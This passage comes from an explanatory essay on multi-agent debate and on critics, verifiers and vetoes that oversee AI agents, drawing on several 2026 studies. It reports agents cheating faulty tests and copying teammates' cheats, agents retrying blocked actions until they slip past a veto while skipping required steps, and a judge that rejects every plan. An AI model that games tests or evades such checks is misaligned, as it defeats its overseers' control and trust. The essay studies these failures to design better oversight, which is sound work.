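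Choi and colleagues also explain why exchanging answers might not help. An agent might keep a tally, with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and so give the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time, and adds a point for each. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the tally becomes 9 to 6, which is still 60%. If four are right, the agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%, but over many rounds the gains and losses cancel out.

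In general, if $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, and the agents it reads have the same average belief as it does, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1}$$

The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round in the experiments, as expected for a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one.

Majority voting can improve accuracy when agents make their mistakes independently. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer without making them more accurate on average, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore lower a group's accuracy even when it doesn't make the typical agent less accurate.

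The researchers also tried ways to make debate favour correct answers. When they used the answer key to keep agents from abandoning right answers, accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. They also had agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time, a rule that a working system could use, and this improved debate to an average of about 76%. This deliberate conformity helped because the majority was usually right, but it didn't beat simply voting at the start.

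### When debate adds something

The agents in this argument count answers without judging them, so an answer with a sound proof counts the same as a guess. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, under which debate can beat a vote. The two are compatible because they make different assumptions about the agents. Which one applies in practice depends on whether real agents give right answers more weight than wrong ones.

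One way to give right answers more weight is to have agents report their confidence. In the example above, if right answers counted for 1.5 points because agents were more confident in them, the agent's expected belief would rise from 60% to about 63% after one round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that confidence helps as long as agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Wu and colleagues point out that models are often highly confident in wrong reasoning, so this condition may not hold. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to judge what they read in a debate, which would also give right answers more weight if the training works.

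Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide a debate's advantage over a vote into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V L$$

*H* is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote misses it, and *R* is how often debate recovers it. *N* is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and *I* is how often debate finds it. *V* is the share the vote gets right, and *L* is how often debate changes that right answer to a wrong one.

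Suppose a majority vote among agents answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On another 15, only a minority of agents has the right answer, and on the last 15, no agent does. If debate corrects 40% of the minority cases and 10% of the cases where no agent was right, but makes 5% of the vote's right answers wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5, or 4 questions. If it makes 12% of those right answers wrong instead, the result is a net loss of about one question. A single actor's corrections and corruptions involve the same trade-off.

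Zhao and colleagues then tested whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. In cases where the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, they showed one agent either a sound argument or an equally long unsound one, with every mention of the answer removed. Sound arguments moved the agent further towards the right answer than unsound ones did, with both models and on both benchmarks. An agent that only counted answers would have responded to both kinds of argument in the same way, so the tally model is incomplete.

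The benefit in practice was modest. With a similar amount of computation, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote among 20 answers. Without 60 questions about morality, that advantage shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. OLMo-3-7B also did better on average with debate but worse on both sets of mathematics problems. In a more careful comparison, a final judge was right 76.5% of the time when it saw only the initial answers and about 78.5% of the time after three rounds of debate. The discussion itself therefore seems to have added about two points.

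Choosing agents with different strengths added another one to two points. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and picked four that could answer different questions. This improves the odds that at least one agent has the right answer, though *MADA-RL* (2026) found no benefit from diverse agents that was distinguishable from chance in ten runs.

Debate may be most useful on hard problems, where a majority is more likely to be wrong. In tests by Yang and colleagues, peer discussion scored at most about two points higher than a single agent on the easiest olympiad problems, and 14 to 20 points higher on most of the harder ones. But it generated almost 13 times as much text, and the comparison didn't include a vote among many separate attempts. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but that these reversals, which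 an immediate vote can't produce, contributed more to accuracy than any other change of position.

### An objector or a rival plan?

Nobody seems to have compared an AI agent that only objects with one that defends a rival plan, as Cosier and Schwenk did with people. The closest experiment is Yang and colleagues' comparison of peers with a lone reviewer, but the peers could also block an answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offering an alternative. Wang and colleagues didn't test the Catfish Agent's objections separately from the answers it suggests.

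The experiment would be easy to set up because *MALLM* (2025), a toolkit for building debates, already has one prompt for getting an agent's feedback on a solution and another for getting a new solution. A researcher could give an actor the same flawed plan many times, along with a list of faults, a counterplan built on opposite assumptions, both, or neither, and keep the messages about equally long. The tasks should be open-ended, like the slow website, so that the actor can also come up with a third plan.

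The evidence is mixed on whether a critic should propose a rival plan. Actors often fail to repair a fault unless the critique specifies the repair, which favours proposing one. But plausible false arguments often led models to adopt wrong answers, so an actor might accept a bad rival plan along with its assumptions, as Cosier and Schwenk feared human planners would.

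## Giving a critic's verdict binding force

An actor that can decline a critique can also discount it. A developer can prevent this by having the system enforce the critic's decisions, but the system will then enforce the critic's mistakes too.

There are several degrees of enforcement. Suppose the calendar agent wants to book Friday, and its critic objects that a guest is on leave:

| Critic's power | What happens next | How a sound objection can still fail |
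|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent reads the objection and books any day it likes | The agent ignores it |
| A duty to answer | The agent must reply before it books | The agent replies and books Friday anyway |
| A veto on stated grounds | The system blocks Friday if the guest really is on leave, and the agent picks another day | The agent picks another bad day |
| Free replacement | The system books whichever day the critic recommends | The critic recommends another bad day |

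Requiring an agent to answer its critic adds less than it seems to. The State Department's Dissent Channel requires officials to reply to dissent, but they can do so without changing anything. When Yang and colleagues made a solver acknowledge every critique, the share of useful critiques it neglected rose from 48.8% to 79.2%, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Perhaps the solver wrote acknowledgements instead of fixing its answers. Requiring it to refute objections with evidence might work better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

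A veto stops one action, but the actor chooses the next one and could keep trying, as the supporters of escalation did with George Ball. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a monitor blocked tool calls that broke procedural rules and sent the model a warning. Models repeated the blocked call on the next turn in at most about 4% of cases for any type of rule. But a model may still make a different call with the same fault.

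If the critic can freely replace the actor's choice with its own, the actor can't ignore the critic, but nothing checks the critic's choice, just as when a critic gives the actor the answer.

### Enforcing a verdict instead of reporting it

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) argue for enforcing a critic's verdicts. They start from ReAct, a common design in which an agent alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. One model chooses the strategy, picks each step and judges whether the result is good enough, so nothing outside the loop can reject its work. They propose separate checks at each level of a task, with ordinary program code enforcing every verdict so that it is "not returned as advice the generator may ignore". Each check can reject work only a limited number of times before the agent stops and reports which check it failed. This limit prevents an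 agent that can't satisfy a check from retrying forever.

The pilot used a small Llama model and five questions, each of which required four linked facts. The plain agent made ten attempts and never reached an answer. Five attempts ended at a 12-step limit, and the other five, which had no step limit, ended when the model's provider cut them off. An agent with enforced checks answered correctly in eight of ten attempts and declined to answer in the other two. Across the whole pilot, eight of the nine corrections came from fixed program checks, such as whether the answer to a "who" question is a person or organisation, and one came from a language-model judge.

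The pilot doesn't show that enforcement caused the checked agents' better results. Those agents also had a rule against repeating an action, and the plain agents with no step limit failed by calling the same tool over and over. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the rule alone might have prevented those failures. They also didn't test an agent that received the same verdicts as advice.

A critic with binding force can stop all work by rejecting every plan. The language-model judge in the pilot rejected all five plans it reviewed, usually because the plan didn't guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same, which no plan could guarantee before the agent looked them up. The system then gave up on planning and tried to answer the question directly. Without that fallback, the judge would have stopped all work. The fallback also happened to help, since only 1 of 12 runs that carried out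 a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of 15 runs without one. Afoud and Wu attribute the judge's weakness to its being the same model as the actor, with the same blind spots. One mistake it did catch was an answer that consisted only of a placeholder, which three lines of code could also detect. They therefore suggest running a judge during development and writing program checks for whatever it repeatedly catches.

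In *EviACT*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the pilot lacks. Their agent repairs software, and its checks include whether a repair compiles and whether the tests that exposed the bug now pass. In one version, the agent received the results as advice. In the other, a repair that failed a check couldn't go on to the next stage, and repeated failures sent the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere. The agent solved 72.7% of 300 tasks with advice and 81.0% with enforcement, a difference of about 25 tasks.

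Part of the benefit of enforcement probably comes from forcing the agent to abandon a wrong idea. In one case, a version without the checks made 19 failed repairs to the wrong file before its budget ran out. Enforcement can also prevent damage the agent can't undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden actions can raise task success as well as safety, because some of them silently corrupt records and leave the task unrecoverable. These results favour enforcing reliable checks. A repair that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, but a critic that judges a plan risky may be mistaken.

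### One review, two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what happens when the critic is less reliable. In one set of tasks, an agent chooses among seven portfolios of public projects. It should choose the one with the greatest public benefit among those that stay within a budget and serve a minimum share of a protected group. A proposal can therefore be correct, violate a requirement, or meet both requirements but offer less public benefit than another portfolio that meets them.

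A reviewer sees the task and the proposal, recommends a portfolio and fills in a record of the relevant figures. Ali applies two rules to the same review. Under broad override, the recommendation replaces the proposal whenever a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, it does so only if the program confirms that the proposal breaks a requirement and the recommended portfolio doesn't. Since the review is identical under both rules, any difference in the outcome comes from the reviewer's power, not its skill.

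In a second, spatial set of tasks, the agent had to choose a policy as close as possible to the preferences of seven parties without straying too far from those of one protected party. Ali tested Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B as reviewers on 96 tasks of each type, with a proposal in each state for every task.

With broad override, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals in the spatial tasks. The gate prevented all of this damage. This table shows how the gate changed the share of tasks that ended with the best option, in percentage points:

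| | Correct proposals | Violations | Acceptable but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

The gate leaves both correct and suboptimal proposals alone, so its rules guarantee that it can't do worse on the correct ones or better on the suboptimal ones. In the experiment's spatial tasks, the reviewers hardly ever found the best policy, so the gate gave up almost nothing. The reviewers were much better at improving portfolios, and there the gate gave up 51 and 88 points.

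Whether the gate helps overall depends on how often the actor's proposals are in each state:

$$\Delta = \sum_s \pi_s \delta_s$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the share of proposals in state *s*, and $\delta_s$ is the gate's effect in that state. Take Mistral's effects on portfolios, and suppose that 70% of an actor's proposals are correct, 10% are violations and 20% are suboptimal. Then

$$0.7 \times 40.6 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-87.5) \approx 11$$

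so the gate gains about 11 points. If only 30% are correct, 10% are violations and 60% are suboptimal, the gate loses about 40 points. Leaving violations aside, Mistral's gate breaks even when about 68% of the proposals are correct, and Qwen's when about 46% are. As with correction and corruption, a better actor has more to lose from a critic that can change anything.

This calculation counts only whether the final choice is best. Reviewers with free power also introduced new violations. With equal numbers of portfolio proposals in each state, the gate raised the share of final choices that met the requirements by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 points for Mistral. If a violation does far more harm than a missed improvement, the gate may be worth having even when Δ is negative.

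Reviewers may have spoiled some of the proposals because their form always asked for a recommendation, although they could recommend keeping the original. Ali therefore ran another test in which reviewers could explicitly retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate if they couldn't verify the comparison. The test included 48 correct, 48 suboptimal and 48 violating spatial proposals. Qwen retained every correct proposal, but also every suboptimal one and 19 of the violating ones. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one, though it also found the best policy for 30 of the suboptimal ones. Neither model ever escalated. Letting a critic approve the plan is therefore not a dependable safeguard until someone has tested how that critic uses the option.

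The 85 spoiled proposals also came from a test that supplied 96 correct ones. When the models made their own proposals for the spatial tasks, Qwen got only 8 of 96 right and Mistral 4. Broad override spoiled 7 of Qwen's 8 correct proposals and corrected 2 others, while it spoiled all 4 of Mistral's and corrected 6. The gate did about 6 points better than broad override for Qwen and 2 points worse for Mistral, though the Mistral difference could easily be chance. These are small models choosing from a short table whose best option a program can calculate, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to open-ended plans, but the formula will if a developer can estimate the shares and the effects.

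### Evidence that a program can check

Most plans don't include figures that a program can compare with a requirement. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to produce checkable evidence for ordinary agent work. One model turns the agent's work into a set of claims. Another turns the original task into a list of required checks without seeing the agent's account of what it did, so the agent can't make the task easier by redescribing it. A critic looks for checks that are missing or too strict. Other models propose how to carry out each check, run it, review the evidence and save it so that someone can repeat the check. No model can award a pass. Program code combines the results and counts a check that crashes as no evidence.

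In one task, an agent had to write fast code for a matrix calculation, and the result had to satisfy a stated equation. The code got full marks on the benchmark's own tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the result did not satisfy the equation. The critic's reputation hardly matters for an objection like this, because anyone can run the code on that input and see it fail.

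Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on 36 computing tasks for which there were both successful and failed attempts. It ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, in 30 of them. A method in which the same model scored a transcript of each attempt managed 24. They also let an agent use the verifier while it worked:

| Benchmark | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
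| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench (computing tasks) | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by about a quadrillionth, too small an error for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent corrected it. But runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and on the first two benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop before the verifier had passed its answer. No agent got the same extra time without the verifier, so some of the gain may come from the additional attempts.

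The verifier failed six times in the ranking test. In two cases it approved failed work because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others it rejected the only successful attempt because it read part of the task too literally, so a system that enforced those verdicts would have blocked correct work. In the remaining two it couldn't run the decisive checks.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which requirements a program can check. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three companies to sort 832 conditions into those a program can check and those that need judgement. The models' answers matched almost perfectly on obvious cases but often differed on conditions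 from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act.

On the rules for a working credit agent, the models erred in the same direction, labelling between 29% and 71% of the 24 conditions that needed judgement as checkable by a program. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. The four models are also fairly old, but a newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. Errors in this direction are more dangerous because the system then enforces a check that doesn't test what the rule requires, and nobody is asked to look again.

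One of the rules forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can't verify this by reading the record's consent field, because the agent fills in that field. A binding check has to read information the agent can't write, such as a log kept by another part of the system. Relying on what the agent had left behind also caused two of the verifier's failures.

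Rhodes proposes testing each check instead of trusting a model's opinion of it. The check must read only fields the agent can't write, its result must change when those fields change in a relevant way, and it must give the same result when someone rewords the record. This procedure rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models wrongly called checkable. But it allowed automatic checks for only 27% of the credit agent's conditions, compared with 56% when unanimous agreement among the models was enough. The rest still need a judge, so a developer who wants to enforce only well-founded verdicts may be unable to enforce most of a rulebook automatically.

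### Complying without improving

A binding verdict might make an actor comply without teaching it to value the critic's judgment. The actor may learn only how to get past the critic. How often it follows the critic also stops being evidence of the critic's influence, because the system guarantees compliance.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, give an example from airline customer service. They compared two vetoes over actions such as cancelling a booking. The first was fixed code that looked only at the details of the requested action and returned a standard error. The other, PolicyGuard, was a language model that read the whole conversation and told the agent what was missing, for example that the customer hadn't yet confirmed. This is the share of 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

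| Agent | No veto | Fixed code | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The fixed code blocked many legitimate actions, and the agents often responded by retrying blindly. Some retries changed the details enough to pass the code but still skipped a required step, such as looking up a booking before changing it. With no veto, Claude skipped a required look-up before 14.7% of the changes it made. This rose to 35.5% with the fixed code, even though every change that went through had satisfied the code, and fell to 4.2% with PolicyGuard.

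PolicyGuard's results don't show that explaining a veto makes it work, because PolicyGuard also had more information. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of it, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, because the verifier couldn't distinguish legitimate actions from forbidden ones. A fairer test of the explanation would let PolicyGuard read everything but return only "blocked". Using a separate verifier did seem to help, although the difference was only four tasks. GPT 5.4 completed 50% of the tasks when it reviewed its own actions with the same rules and checklist, and 58% when a separate copy had to authorise them.

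A rejection may also have little effect on other agents that see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes teams of agents that could pass a faulty automated test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat themselves. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because in another experiment 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Experiments that changed only the label on a cheat provide stronger evidence. Agents copied the cheat less often when the team's record marked it as rejected than when it was marked as accepted, but most still copied it.

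Explaining what was wrong worked better, if the explanation came early enough. When one teammate's cheat appeared without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 of 80 after an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. For the OpenAI model, a verdict that blocked one piece of work wasn't enough to change what other agents did next.

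An actor that trains under a veto may also fail to learn what the veto is for. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program blocked dangerous moves while simple agents learned to play a snake game. When the researchers removed the block, these agents did worse than one that had trained without it, even if every blocked move had carried a penalty. The block had kept them from experiencing the consequences of a dangerous move. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents kept most of their performance after losing a block, especially when the researchers withdrew it gradually. They still broke safety rules sometimes, but much less than agents that had never had the block. Neither experiment used language models, but a developer could try enforcing a critic's verdicts less and less often in a simulation where mistakes do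 no harm.

A developer can measure the influence of a critic with veto power by tracking what the actor proposes before the critic reviews it. If the critic blocks 20% of the actor's first proposals in both January and June, on tasks of the same difficulty, the actor has complied without improving. The developer can also make some verdicts advisory during testing and check whether the actor still follows the sound ones.

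For some actions, it hardly matters whether the critic influences the agent. A veto that reliably stops an agent from deleting the wrong files works whatever the agent has learned. But a veto covers only the faults that someone has specified. The critic that checks the guests' calendars can block a Friday meeting because someone is on leave, but it can't enforce an objection that the meeting is a bad idea, so it still has to persuade the agent of that.
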